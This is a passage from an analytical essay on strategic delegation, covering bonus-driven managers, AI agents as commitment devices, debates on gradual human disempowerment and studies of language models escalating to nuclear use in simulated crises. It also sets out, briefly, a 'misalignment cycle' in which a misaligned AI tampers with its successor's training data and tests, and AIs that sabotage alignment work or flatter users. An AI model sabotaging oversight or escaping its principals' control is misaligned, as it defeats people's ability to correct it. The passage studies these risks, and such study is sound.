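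Bloomfield used a firm's production costs to measure how aggressively it competed. When a firm adopted revenue-based pay, these costs were about 5 percent higher, whether or not it had to disclose the contract. In industries with strategic substitutes, rivals appeared to give way, but only in response to contracts they could see. A one-standard-deviation increase in rivals' disclosed use of revenue-based pay was associated with a 2.6 percent reduction in a firm's own production costs. Bloomfield found no relation when counting all revenue-based pay, disclosed or not.

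This last result matters most to a counselor, because in the laboratory rivals had barely retreated or had even retaliated. It is also the weakest part of the study, since firms chose their own contracts and Bloomfield describes the findings on production as suggestive. The evidence that firms changed their contracts is stronger, but companies with December year-ends differ from the rest, and the data show only whether an executive had revenue-based pay, not how much weight it carried.

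Sorting industries by how they compete is harder still. Bloomfield used three methods, which gave the same overall result but often classified particular industries differently. The main method estimates how a firm's gains from extra sales vary with its rivals' sales. Its correlation with a second method, based on how much firms invest in plant and equipment, was only 0.12. For example, the main method places food products among the industries with strategic complements, while the second places them among those with strategic substitutes. Bloomfield finds it reassuring that such different measures gave the same overall result, but because they classify industries so differently, at least one of them must misclassify many firms.

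*Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment* (Bloomfield, 2021), the published version of the study, also reports that the change in pay coincided with higher spending on production and lower profit margins. This is what one would expect from the two-firm market when both owners pay a bonus. The disclosure rule was meant to protect shareholders, but it may have made it easier for companies to compete away their profits.

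### What rivals can see of an AI agent

A company might announce which AI model runs its affairs, and rivals might be able to confirm it, but they are much less likely to see the instructions the company has given the model. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how much the choice of model and the instructions each matter. In the study, language models played the same race between safe and unsafe development that human participants had played.

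In the two-player races, each of seven models competed against a copy of itself. The models behaved very differently over the first five rounds.

| Player | Share of unsafe choices, rounds 1–5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Human participants | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

A rival who knew which model it faced could thus predict a good deal about its behavior, provided nobody had given the model special instructions. The researchers also tried adding a persona, a description of the executive for whom the model was acting. The six personas ranged from very cautious to very fond of risk. When GPT-5-nano was leading or tied for the lead in races with three to five players, it chose Unsafe 5.9 percent of the time with the two most cautious personas and 63.2 percent of the time with the two boldest.

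The same personas moved GPT-5.4-nano's rate of choosing Unsafe when it was in front from 3.3 to 99.3 percent. Without a persona, it chose Unsafe 83.6 percent of the time in that position, while GPT-5-nano did so 19.7 percent of the time. A sentence or so of hidden text can therefore matter as much as the choice of model. A rival who knew only the models' names would expect GPT-5.4-nano to be the more reckless, yet with a cautious persona it was safer than GPT-5-nano with none. Across all the models that Pham and colleagues tested with the full range of personas, going from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

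Even a rival who could read the instructions might mispredict the agent. Pham and colleagues warn that a model can make valid moves without following the game. They tested one model in detail, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time. But it correctly reconstructed the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time, updated it after a move 22 percent of the time, and calculated expected payoffs 17 percent of the time. Telling the race as a different story, with the same rules, shifted its rate of unsafe play by as much as 34 points from the rate under an abstract description. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is small, and the seven models in the table, which did not take this test, may track the race much better. Until someone tests them, their choices are evidence of how they respond to particular prompts, but only weak evidence of a strategy that a rival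 could rely on.

Rivals can also learn from what an agent does. After five rounds of play, a simple classifier could tell which of seven models or a human was playing with 39 percent accuracy, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing. It recognized one of the Gemini models almost every time. In a long contest, conduct can therefore partly replace disclosure, as it did between the learning programs in Kolumbus and Nisan's market. But a rival that learns only from conduct would respond the same way to a patient principal who made the same moves herself. Past moves also don't guarantee the next one if the principal can change the agent's instructions.

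An owner who wants to cancel a manager's bonus needs the manager's consent, and the manager might refuse or tell others. But a company that wants a less aggressive AI agent can edit its prompt in seconds, and the agent has no contract to enforce. Preferences built in by training take longer to change, but the company can still switch to another model. Publishing the prompt therefore proves little unless rivals can also verify that the company is still using it.

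### The right to take back control

*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes an agent with irreversible instructions as a device that commits its principal to a course of action. The commitment is useful only if the principal cannot easily take control back, but a prudent principal would want to keep that power.

How much of that power a principal can keep depends on the contest. Suppose owner 1 has published her manager's bonus, but firm 2 believes there is some chance that she will quietly take over the decision before output is set. Write *s* for the chance that the manager is still in charge. If she takes over whenever she can, and chooses the best bonus with this in mind, her expected profit is

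3600 / (9 − *s*)

This is 450 if she can never take back control and 400 if she always can. With an even chance it is about 424, so she keeps a little less than half of the gain. The more likely she is to be able to take back control, the less the agent is worth.

In Schelling's game, Row loses its whole gain once the chance of recall, *r*, exceeds one-third. Column gets 3 by playing left. If it plays right, it gets 2 if the agent is still in charge and 5 if Row has taken the move back. Playing right is therefore worth 2 + 3*r* on average, which exceeds 3 when *r* is above one-third. Below that, Column still plays left and Row still gets 5, so Row can keep up to a one-in-three chance of stopping the agent without losing any of the gain, as long as Column doesn't overestimate that chance.

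A principal might try to escape the dilemma by keeping an off-switch only for malfunctions. In principle this would leave the threat intact, since a rival's defiance is not a malfunction. But the rival has to believe that the principal wouldn't use the switch if the threat failed, which is when the principal would most want to use it. An outsider could hold the switch instead, but outsiders can be bought off, a problem Schelling's house buyer also faced.

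## Counting the cost of losing control of the agent

In the two-firm market, the owner keeps the profit no matter how hard her manager competes. A principal that hands control to an AI has no such guarantee, because the AI may win the contest and then use the gains for its own aims.

A small risk of losing control can cancel the gains from commitment. With a bonus of 15, owner 1 earned 450 instead of 400, so she should run the firm herself if the manager has more than one chance in nine of taking the whole profit. The limit is the same when both owners pay a bonus of 12, since each earns 288 with a manager and would earn 256 without one. In the race with three equal racers, a principal whose rivals had both delegated expected 1/15 with an agent and 1/16 without one, so a one-in-sixteen chance of losing control would cancel the gain.

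If the AI is also much better at the work than its principal, however, the principal might accept a larger risk.

### An offer of a stronger successor

In the online debate that followed the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, one participant imagined an honest, intent-aligned AI offering to build a successor to itself. The successor would have only a 90 percent chance of being aligned, but if it was aligned, the AI's principal would win. The participant thought people would probably accept.

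A loyal counselor needs more numbers than that, and the ones here are only illustrative. Two equal sides compete for a prize worth 1. If neither hands control to a more aggressive agent, each wins half the time. If only one does, it wins 70 percent of the time and keeps control of the agent in 90 percent of those wins, so it gets the prize 63 percent of the time. The side that refused wins the other 30 percent of the time. If both hand over control, each wins half the time and gets the prize 45 percent of the time.

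The counselor should recommend accepting whether the rival refuses (63 points against 50) or accepts (45 against 30). Yet both sides would be better off if both refused, because each would then get 50 points instead of 45. The 5-point difference is each side's half of the 10 percent risk that the winner's successor escapes control.

Accepting a successor can be worthwhile even if its chance of alignment is below 90 percent. A principal that accepts alone gains if 0.7 times the chance of alignment exceeds 0.5, which requires a chance above about 71 percent. Once the rival has accepted, the principal gains if 0.5 times the chance of alignment exceeds 0.3, which requires a chance above 60 percent. A counselor who advised against a successor with a 65 percent chance of alignment should therefore recommend it once the rival accepts one, even though it is no safer than before.

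A more powerful successor lowers the required chance of alignment further. If it were certain to beat a cautious rival, an even chance of alignment would be enough. But *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which examines a race between states to build artificial superintelligence, argues that such a system would give a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is also when its makers are most likely to lose control of it. Suppose a stronger successor beats a cautious rival 90 percent of the time but has only a 70 percent chance of being aligned. A side that accepts it alone still gets the prize 63 percent of the time, but if both sides accept, each gets it only 35 percent of the time.

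The calculations so far are based on the assumption that an escaped successor is no worse for the principal than defeat. If the successor also harms both sides, the counselor has to subtract that harm. A principal that accepts first creates a 7 percent risk of an escape, and the harm would have to be almost twice the value of the prize to make refusal better. If the rival has already accepted, the risk is 7 percent even if the principal refuses, and accepting raises it only to 10 percent. The harm would then have to exceed five times the value of the prize to make refusal better.

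*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a similar race model, in which a state is considering breaking an agreement. Cooperation is worth 1, winning is worth some multiple of that, and a catastrophe leaves both sides with 0. The chance that the first state to break the agreement wins depends on how quickly the other finds out. Suppose winning is worth 2, defeat is worth 0, and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. If the first state builds a lead in secret and, barring catastrophe, wins 70 percent of the time, its expected value is 1.26. If the other state notices at once and the first state's chance of winning falls to 50 percent, its expected value is 0.9, less than it would get by cooperating.

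These payoffs are twice those in the successor example. A principal that accepts a stronger successor would rather hide it, because the rival's best response is to accept one too, whereas a principal that appoints an aggressive agent wants the rival to know and back down.

### How bad it would be for the rival to win

A principal may see some value in the rival's victory. A beaten company may survive as a smaller one, and a government may prefer a foreign power's dominance to a world that nobody controls. Here *v* is the value of the rival's victory as a share of the value of the principal's own victory. If the rival wins but its successor escapes control, the principal gets nothing.

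| Value of the rival's victory (*v*) | Neither accepts | Only the principal accepts | Only the rival accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.630 | 0.300 | 0.450 |
| 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.780 | 0.615 | 0.675 |
| 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.855 | 0.773 | 0.788 |
| 0.90 | 0.950 | 0.900 | 0.867 | 0.855 |

If the rival refuses, the principal gets 0.5 + 0.5*v* by refusing and 0.63 + 0.3*v* by accepting, so accepting is better only if *v* is below 0.65. If the rival accepts, the principal gets 0.3 + 0.63*v* by refusing and 0.45 + 0.45*v* by accepting, so accepting is better only if *v* is below about 0.83. When *v* is above about 0.83, a loyal counselor would recommend refusing whatever the rival does.

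Between the two limits, the principal does better by accepting only if the rival accepts too. When *v* is 0.75, for example, the principal should accept only if it thinks the rival is more than 57 percent likely to accept. *The Manhattan Trap* calls this a trust dilemma, and argues that states considering a race to superintelligence are in one. With the numbers used here, they would be in one only for a narrow range of *v*. But the paper also counts the danger that a rival state would respond to a superintelligence project with military force. If acceptance by either side brought a risk of war that left both sides worse off by 0.1, the lower limit would fall from 0.65 to 0.15 and the upper limit would not change, so most principals would face a trust dilemma.

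*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead assumes that each state wants to be ahead. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a positive "rivalry coefficient" times the rival's capability, and concludes that both sides will cut alignment to the lowest workable level. In the successor example, a positive coefficient corresponds to a negative *v*. If the rival's victory would be as bad for the principal as the principal's own victory would be good, *v* is −1, and a 43 percent chance of alignment is enough to make accepting the successor worthwhile, whether or not the rival has accepted a similar one.

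This conclusion depends on the security formula's omission of a term for losing control. The formula includes both sides' capabilities but leaves out the risk of losing control of them, on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misalignment a future one. A loyal counselor should also weigh future losses by their size and likelihood. A *v* of −1 also implies that the principal would rather lose the prize to an escaped AI than to its rival, and the counselor should ask whether the principal really believes this.

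*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that some officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. The 10 percent risk in the offer is within that range. A counselor who exaggerated what the rival would do after winning could therefore persuade a principal to hand over control without misstating the successor's chance of alignment.

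### Whether keeping control costs once or forever

The offer assumes that the principal must give up some safety to win. Participants in the online debate disagreed about how long this remains true.

The participant who imagined the offer also described two teams of humans and AIs. Each team decides whether its humans should stay in charge for the next week, and the team with more power at the end of the week survives. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B asks for the same, provided its humans are sure to stay in charge. The participant predicted that team A would survive, but that its humans would no longer be in charge.

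A skeptic of gradual disempowerment questioned why only one team should survive, and argued that team B's instruction to its AI put the team at a needless disadvantage. Team B could instead ask its AI to make the humans as powerful as possible. If the AI is aligned, it can then do everything team A's AI does and let the humans decide later what to do with the winnings. Keeping the humans alive in the meantime would take only a tiny share of the resources.

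The skeptic also considered what would happen if alignment were still unsolved. Suppose team B's lead over team A is equally likely to be anywhere from minus three months to plus three, and the team that finishes first takes everything. Team B pauses for a month to work on alignment and has a 50 percent chance of solving it. It now has a one-third chance of finishing first, because its lead must have been more than a month, so its chance of both winning and keeping control is one in six. The skeptic accepted that this is only a third of the original one-half, but regarded it as a one-time loss. On this view, the other side's argument works only if keeping control puts team B at a disadvantage that never ends.

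A loyal counselor would find it hard to recommend even one month-long pause in such a close race. Team B would finish first half the time if it didn't pause, so the pause is worthwhile only if the untested AI has less than a one-in-three chance of being aligned. With a successor that had a 90 percent chance of being aligned, team B could win the prize 45 percent of the time without pausing. A pause that made alignment certain would improve on that only if it lasted less than about nine days.

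When the contest is not winner-takes-all, it matters more whether the cost is permanent, though its size matters too. Suppose two groups start with equal resources, which grow by 10 percent a year if fully reinvested, and one group spends some of its resources on keeping its humans in control.

| What the group spends on control | Its share of all resources after a century |
|---|---|
| A tenth of its resources, once | 47% |
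| One percent of each year's growth | 48% |
| Half of each year's growth | 1% |

A small permanent cost can therefore do less damage over a century than a moderate one-time cost. Participants in the debate also disagreed about how large the cost would be. One put the cost of feeding everyone at about 1 percent of the world's output today, and expected that share to fall as AI made the economy larger. Another replied that letting people live as comfortably as they do now would take close to all of today's output, though that share would also shrink as the economy grew.

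The argument that keeping humans in control would be a large and permanent disadvantage rests partly on speed. If AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organization that waits days for its humans to decide may not survive. The skeptic answered that humans can leave every decision to AI as long as they still own the proceeds. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly notes that an owner could compete by letting AI make as much money as possible without any oversight. This works only if the AI is aligned, and the participant who proposed the two teams expected thorough checks for that to stay very costly even if alignment itself was solved. Rivals willing to skip the checks would then have a lasting advantage, whether or not their AI was safe.

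Kulveit, replying to Davidson, noted that property rights depend on the state to enforce them, so people who live entirely on what their AI earns rely on the state more than before. According to another reply, someone who loses their savings but can still work won't starve, while a pensioner who loses their pension may.

The strongest reason to expect a one-time cost is that AI can help to align its successors. Davidson argued that AI may not stay partly aligned for long. Each generation can make the next one safer if it is aligned well enough to make progress on the problem, but otherwise progress stalls and the AI may even sabotage the work. Davidson also allowed that alignment may become harder as AI grows more intelligent and takes on more complex work, in which case the cost could continue despite the help of millions of AI researchers.

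*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes the worse path as a "misalignment cycle". A misaligned AI that does a company's AI research could tamper with the data used to train its successor, or with the tests meant to reveal problems. The company might then use the successor to build the next generation, and each misaligned system would be more capable than the last.

The 90 percent offer is less attractive if the principal has to accept it repeatedly. Suppose each generation has a 90 percent chance of being aligned if its predecessor was, and no chance otherwise. After four generations, the chance that the latest one is aligned has fallen to 66 percent, too low for a principal to accept when its rival refuses. After five it is 59 percent, too low even if the rival has accepted. The counselor should therefore ask how many successors the contest will require, and who ran the tests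 that produced the 90 percent figure.

### Whether an honest advisor protects its principal

The skeptic in the debate expected people to ask their AI advisors what would happen if they organized a company or government in a certain way. If the advisor predicted that all humans would lose power, the person asking would choose something else. They wouldn't need to care about humanity to do so, because shareholders, board members and heads of government want to keep their own power. Davidson made a similar argument about the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies. If they had solved alignment, they could have truthful, superintelligent assistants to warn them of a coming catastrophe.

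Such an advisor protects its principal from blunders, but accepting the successor offer isn't one. The AI openly states the 10 percent risk, and a principal that values the rival's victory at less than 0.65 should accept even after hearing the warning. The skeptic noted that problems requiring coordination might be an exception to the argument, and the offer is such a problem. On this point, the two sides disagree mainly about how often principals will face such offers.

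An honest advisor can also recommend the handover because the principal cares little about the distant future. One of the paper's authors, replying to Davidson, described a deal in which someone is rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI takes over and does as it pleases. A principal who values each year 3 percent less than the one before places only about 5 percent of the total value after the first century. If the deal raised such a principal's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent, a loyal counselor would recommend it. The author added that every such deal puts pressure on others to make one, because even people who care about the distant future need power now to influence it.

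The counselor might ask whether the principal would still care so little about the distant future after thinking it over. Researchers had already argued about how an AI should handle its principal's mistakes. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) considers the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence, a similarly sized group of humans has a comparable one. Wei Dai objected in the comments that humans make many errors in pursuing their own goals. An AI that defers to those errors will do worse than one that plans for its goals without them, and unaligned rivals can exploit the difference.

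Christiano replied that the AI's instruction would be closer to making money for the users and ensuring that they remain in control of the company and its profits than to a narrow order such as starting a car company because car companies sound profitable. The AI would work out how to do this from what the users would want on reflection. This answers much of the objection about competence, but other participants were still unsure what should happen if what a user would want on reflection conflicted with what the user wants today. Christiano also worried that people might hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

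There may be too few honest advisors anyway. Davidson, trying to make the strongest case for the opposing view, imagined a market in which customers prefer AI that flatters them and justifies what they are already doing. Developers might then stop offering truthful AI on subjects that made their own products look bad, and come to believe their own excuses, so nobody would hear the warning. Davidson found this coherent but unlikely, partly because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its work, and that honesty may carry over to other subjects. He guessed that all humans losing power even with alignment solved was about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people.

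### Representatives of unequal strength

Kulveit (2025) argued in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that giving every person an aligned AI would help somewhat but not solve the problem, because companies and states would have AI representatives too.

A large company can already afford better lawyers than a person who sues it. But the company still relies on human thinking, so a clever opponent sometimes wins. If both sides rely on AI, the company can pay for a more capable model and let it think for longer. Even if everyone had equally capable AI, the company could run many copies that share information and pursue a single plan, while individuals' representatives would have to reconcile many different aims. Someone who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper made a similar point in a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, saying that even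 fully aligned personal representatives might fail to solve collective action problems in people's favor.

Kulveit acknowledged that nobody has a good theory of how differences in thinking power affect the outcome of a negotiation. His research group had tried to study this by having AIs bargain with each other, but cut nearly all of the work for lack of funding. The argument is therefore a plausible guess about who would win, and it implies only that weaker principals would lose influence to stronger ones. Davidson accepts that most people could lose out in this way, but describes the result as power concentrating among a few people.

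Kulveit doubts that even those few would keep it. In his reply to Davidson, he argued that the person nominally in charge of a large organization often serves it more than directs it, and that an organization's AI would be aligned to the organization. His example was Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that began collecting customs for the king in about the 13th century. The monarch once had a lot of say over the money but now has very little. Another commenter objected that British kings had not lost their power so quietly. Charles I was executed, a later king was overthrown, and their successors gave up what remained after seeing what happened to monarchs who resisted.

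The dispute affects what it means for a counselor to be loyal. A counselor that serves a company may recommend a handover that keeps the company competitive but leaves its chief executive only signing off on decisions, while one that serves the chief executive should advise against that handover. Davidson asked why the people at the top wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. They could do so only if they had checked beforehand whether the counselor served them or their organization.

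### When handing over is the better choice

Losing influence isn't always bad. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view, and compared it to the decline of the aristocracy during the industrial revolution. This matters to a loyal counselor only if its principal shares that point of view.

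Davidson argued that humans are often closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI might pursue their interests far better than they do themselves. Even a selfish principal could accept this reason for handing over control. Davidson wrote that refusing to hand over control to such an AI could be "a grave mistake", and compared letting humans keep making the big decisions with letting a ten-year-old make them.

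In the successor example, an aligned successor's better management of the prize would make winning it worth more. If both sides accept, each has a 45 percent chance of winning and keeping control, compared with 50 percent if both refuse. Both would therefore gain from accepting if better management raised the prize's value by more than 11 percent. If the successor had only a 75 percent chance of being aligned, the prize would have to be worth at least a third more.

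## What happens when every side follows the advice

When every principal has a loyal counselor, aggression can grow as two principals keep adjusting their agents to each other, as more rivals enter, or as agents appoint harsher agents of their own. In the market where the price is 60 minus total output, a counselor can calculate how far aggression grows in each case.

### Two owners who keep adjusting

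Suppose the two owners take turns revising their managers' sales bonuses, each responding to the bonus she sees at the other firm. The best bonus for an owner to offer is 15 minus a quarter of her rival's.

| | Firm 1's bonus | Firm 2's bonus | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Owner 1 moves | 15 | 0 | 450 | 225 |
| Owner 2 responds | 15 | 11.25 | 295 | 253 |
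| Owner 1 responds | 12.19 | 11.25 | 297 | 286 |
| Owner 2 responds | 12.19 | 11.95 | 289 | 286 |

The bonuses approach 12 and each owner's profit approaches 288. The bonuses settle because when one owner changes a bonus, the other changes theirs by only a quarter as much, in the opposite direction.

Retaliation can also stabilize, at a higher level of aggression. If both sides kept adding three-quarters of a unit for each extra unit from the other, roughly as managers without a bonus did in Huck and colleagues' experiment, each response would be smaller than the last, and an initial increase of one unit would grow to a total of four across both sides. Escalation would continue without limit only if each side matched or exceeded the other's latest increase.

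Owner 1's advantage lasts until owner 2 responds, so the counselor has to estimate the delay. With a gain of 50 a year before the response and a loss of 112 a year after it, and ignoring interest, the appointment is profitable only if the response takes more than about 69 percent of the time the market will last. This assumes that owner 2 would not have hired an aggressive manager on her own. If she would have done so soon anyway, owner 1 loses little by going first.

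### More rivals

With more firms, the same advice does more damage. Suppose there are *n* firms and each owner chooses her manager's bonus, with every bonus visible before the managers choose their outputs. A manager's best output is the price plus his bonus, *q*ᵢ = *P* + *k*ᵢ. Adding up all the outputs gives

*P* = (60 − *K*) / (*n* + 1)

where *K* is the sum of the bonuses. If an owner raises her bonus by 1, the price falls by 1/(*n* + 1) and her firm's output rises by *n*/(*n* + 1). At her best bonus, the loss from the lower price equals the gain from the extra sales:

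*q*ᵢ/(*n* + 1) = *P* × *n*/(*n* + 1)

Each firm therefore produces *nP*, total output is *n*²*P*, and the price is 60/(*n*² + 1). *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2011) gives the same result for any market with straight-line demand and a constant cost per unit.

| Firms | Price without managers | Price with managers | Bonus | Profit without managers | Profit with managers | Profit of an owner who alone pays no bonus |
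|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 12 | 400 | 288 | 256 |
| 3 | 15 | 6 | 12 | 225 | 108 | 81 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.31 | 9.23 | 100 | 27 | 15 |

When *n* owners all hire aggressive managers, the price falls as low as it would with *n*² firms without managers, so three firms with such managers compete as hard as nine without them. The managers are no more aggressive with three firms than with two, and they are less aggressive with five. Owners still lose more when there are more firms, because each manager's extra output lowers the price for more rivals, who are all producing extra too.

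Refusing the advice also costs an owner more as the number of firms grows. If only one owner pays no bonus, she loses 11 percent of her profit with two firms, 25 percent with three and 44 percent with five. A counselor in a crowded market would therefore recommend the aggressive manager more firmly, even though the owners as a group lose a larger share of their profits when they all follow the advice.

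Scrimitore found that as more firms in a market of fixed size hire such managers, profits fall both for the firms that have them and for those that don't. In the market with three firms, the first owner to hire one raises her profit from 225 to 300, while the other two owners' profits fall to 100 each. When a second owner hires, the two with managers earn 169 each, less than the 225 they earned before anyone hired, and the third earns 56. The third owner therefore gains by hiring too, and then all three earn 108.

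The mutual loss depends on the managers choosing their outputs at the same time. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos studied managers who choose one after another, each seeing the earlier choices. With two firms and no bonuses, the first to choose earns 450 and the second 225. When the owners can set bonuses beforehand, the first firm's owner pays none and the second firm's owner pays 20. The first owner then earns 200 and the second 300, so the second is better off even though both followed good advice. With three firms, bonuses raise the last firm's earnings from 56 to 78 but cut the first's from 225 to 44 and the second's from 113 to 67.

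### Agents who appoint agents

An agent can have a loyal counselor too. If a manager who earns a bonus asks how to do best by his own measure, the counselor may advise him to put an even more aggressive deputy in charge, and the deputy can then ask the same question.

Suppose each of the two firms has *m* layers of agents, and its last agent sets its output. Both firms make the appointments in each layer at the same time, and everyone sees them before the next layer begins. Appointments cost nothing, and nobody can cancel them.

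Write *s* for how much the price falls when a firm sells one more unit, after the rival has reacted. A decision-maker with a bonus of *k* per unit wants an output at which

*P* + *k* = *sq*

The last agents choose at the same time, so each takes the rival's output as fixed and *s* is 1. Whoever appointed the last agent knows that the rival's agent will react. By the rule above, the rival cuts its output by 1/(1 + *s*) for each extra unit, so the price falls by only *s*/(1 + *s*). One layer up, *s* is therefore 1/2, then 1/3, and so on. An owner above *m* layers faces an *s* of 1/(*m* + 1). She has no bonus, so she wants her firm to produce (*m* + 1)*P*. When both owners do this, *P* = 60 − 2(*m* + 1)*P*, which gives

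*P* = 60 / (2*m* + 3)

| Layers of agents | Price | Each owner's profit | Bonus of the first agent | Bonus of the last agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 400 | – | – |
| 1 | 12 | 288 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 8.57 | 220 | 4.29 | 17.14 |
| 3 | 6.67 | 178 | 2.22 | 20 |

In *Limit theorems for recursive delegation equilibria*, Koray and Sertel (2022) proved that each principal in a two-firm market of this kind has an incentive to lengthen her chain if appointments cost nothing. As the chains grow longer, the price and the owners' profits approach zero, and output rises toward the level that is best for buyers and firms together.

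Suppose both firms have one layer and only owner 1 adds another, by making an appointment before owner 2 makes hers. Owner 1's profit rises from 288 to 300 and owner 2's falls to 200. If owner 2 adds a layer too, both earn 220. But if firm 1's extra appointment comes after owner 2 has fixed her manager's bonus, owner 2 can anticipate it, and she earns 300 while owner 1 earns 200. A counselor should therefore recommend a longer chain only if it lets the principal commit before the rival does.

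The last two columns of the table show why the chain is hard to supervise. Koray and Sertel found that as chains grow longer, the goal an owner gives her first agent gets closer to plain profit. With three layers, that agent has a bonus of only 2.22, while the agent who sets the output has a bonus of 20. An owner who inspected only her own appointee would find him nearly as restrained as she is. To know how aggressively her firm will compete, she would have to inspect every later appointment or forbid her agent to delegate.

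The cost of appointing deputies would stop the process fairly early. The gain from being the only owner to add a layer falls from 50 for the first layer to 12 for the second and less than 5 for the third. The gain from matching the rival's extra layer falls from 63 to 20 and then to 9. If each appointment cost the owner 10, both owners would stop at two layers. A human deputy's salary could easily exceed these gains, but copying an AI agent and changing its instructions may cost very little.

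### Who gains from the escalation

In a market, the buyers gain. Their surplus, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, rises in the two-firm market from 800 without managers to 1,152 when both owners pay a bonus of 12. Buyers gain 352, while the owners together lose 224. With very long chains, buyers would get almost 1,800 and owners almost nothing.

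The owners may respond by merging. *Delegation and Endogenous Mergers in Oligopoly* shows that aggressive managers greatly increase the incentive to merge, and that buyers and firms together can end up worse off than if owners had never used such managers. In the market with three firms, two firms without managers earn 450 together if they stay separate and 400 if they merge, so they stay separate. With managers, they earn 216 if they stay separate and 288 if they merge, so they merge. Buyers still pay less after this merger than they would without managers (12 instead of 15), but further mergers could reverse that.

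In a race that risks a shared disaster, there may be nobody who gains as the buyers do. When all three racers in the earlier illustration appointed aggressive agents, their combined expected payoff fell from 1/3 to 1/5. The entire loss came from a higher chance that the prize would be destroyed, so nobody received what the racers lost. People outside the race might benefit from getting the technology sooner, which the illustration leaves out, but many of them would also suffer in the disaster. In a war, civilians on both sides may lose more than the governments that chose the agents.

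The market also has a built-in limit, because nobody gains by producing more once the price has fallen to the cost of production. A race or a war may have no such limit short of disaster.

### AI agents in simulated nuclear crises

Several researchers have put AI agents in charge of opposing sides. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

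Each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time from a list of actions, described in words, that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the program replaced an action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and told only the side whose action it had changed.

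At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited strikes, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, the crisis escalated to the threat of a strategic strike, an attack on the other country as a whole. All-out nuclear war was rare. A model deliberately chose it once, and accidents escalated two other extreme actions into it.

Payne's most useful result for a counselor is that opponents backed down after only 25 percent of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, and after only 18 percent of actions that involved tactical nuclear use or anything more severe. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but in the whole tournament they never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, from a minimal one to surrender.

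Even so, an aggressive agent could win. In games without a deadline, Claude escalated steadily and won all six of its games against the other two models, while GPT-5.2 held back and lost all four of its own. A counselor who looked only at those results would recommend an agent like Claude. But the agent that did better against a restrained opponent was more dangerous when both sides had it. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by turn 4, and their game was over by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling, which covers alerts and demonstrations.

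The same agents behaved differently under a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its win rate rose from zero to 75 percent. In one game, it struck on the final turn after its opponent had come to expect restraint. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, a principal who chose GPT-5.2 for its restraint in games without a deadline would have badly misjudged how it behaved under one.

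A larger study had less alarming results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios written by experts. About half concerned escalation and offered three options: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and some of the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

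Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers on escalation. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the choice of models cannot fully explain why Payne found so much more nuclear use.

Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, nearly half of all games would include it at least once. The rest may come from the exchange of moves, since a model in Payne's games faced an opponent who had just escalated, while Jensen and colleagues asked single questions that no opponent answered. It may also come from the instructions. Payne's scenarios included warnings to some leaders that their opportunity might not come again, and described one side's leader as tolerant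 of risk. Each game also had to produce a winner.

Jensen and colleagues found that the models often gave inconsistent answers. All five answers to the same question on escalation matched only 43 percent of the time, and for 24 percent of the questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A counselor who tested an agent once would learn little about what it would do next time. Payne's tournament had only 21 games, often just one for a given pair and scenario, so some of the apparent differences between models may also be due to chance.

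### What the simulations can test

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) changed one feature of a simple conflict and kept the rest the same. In each period, every agent chose to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. The best outcome for an agent was to attack alone, followed by peace, then mutual attack, then being attacked while doing nothing. Four models each played 20 games in each of four versions.

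| Version of the game | Share of games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two agents, known length of ten periods | 100% |
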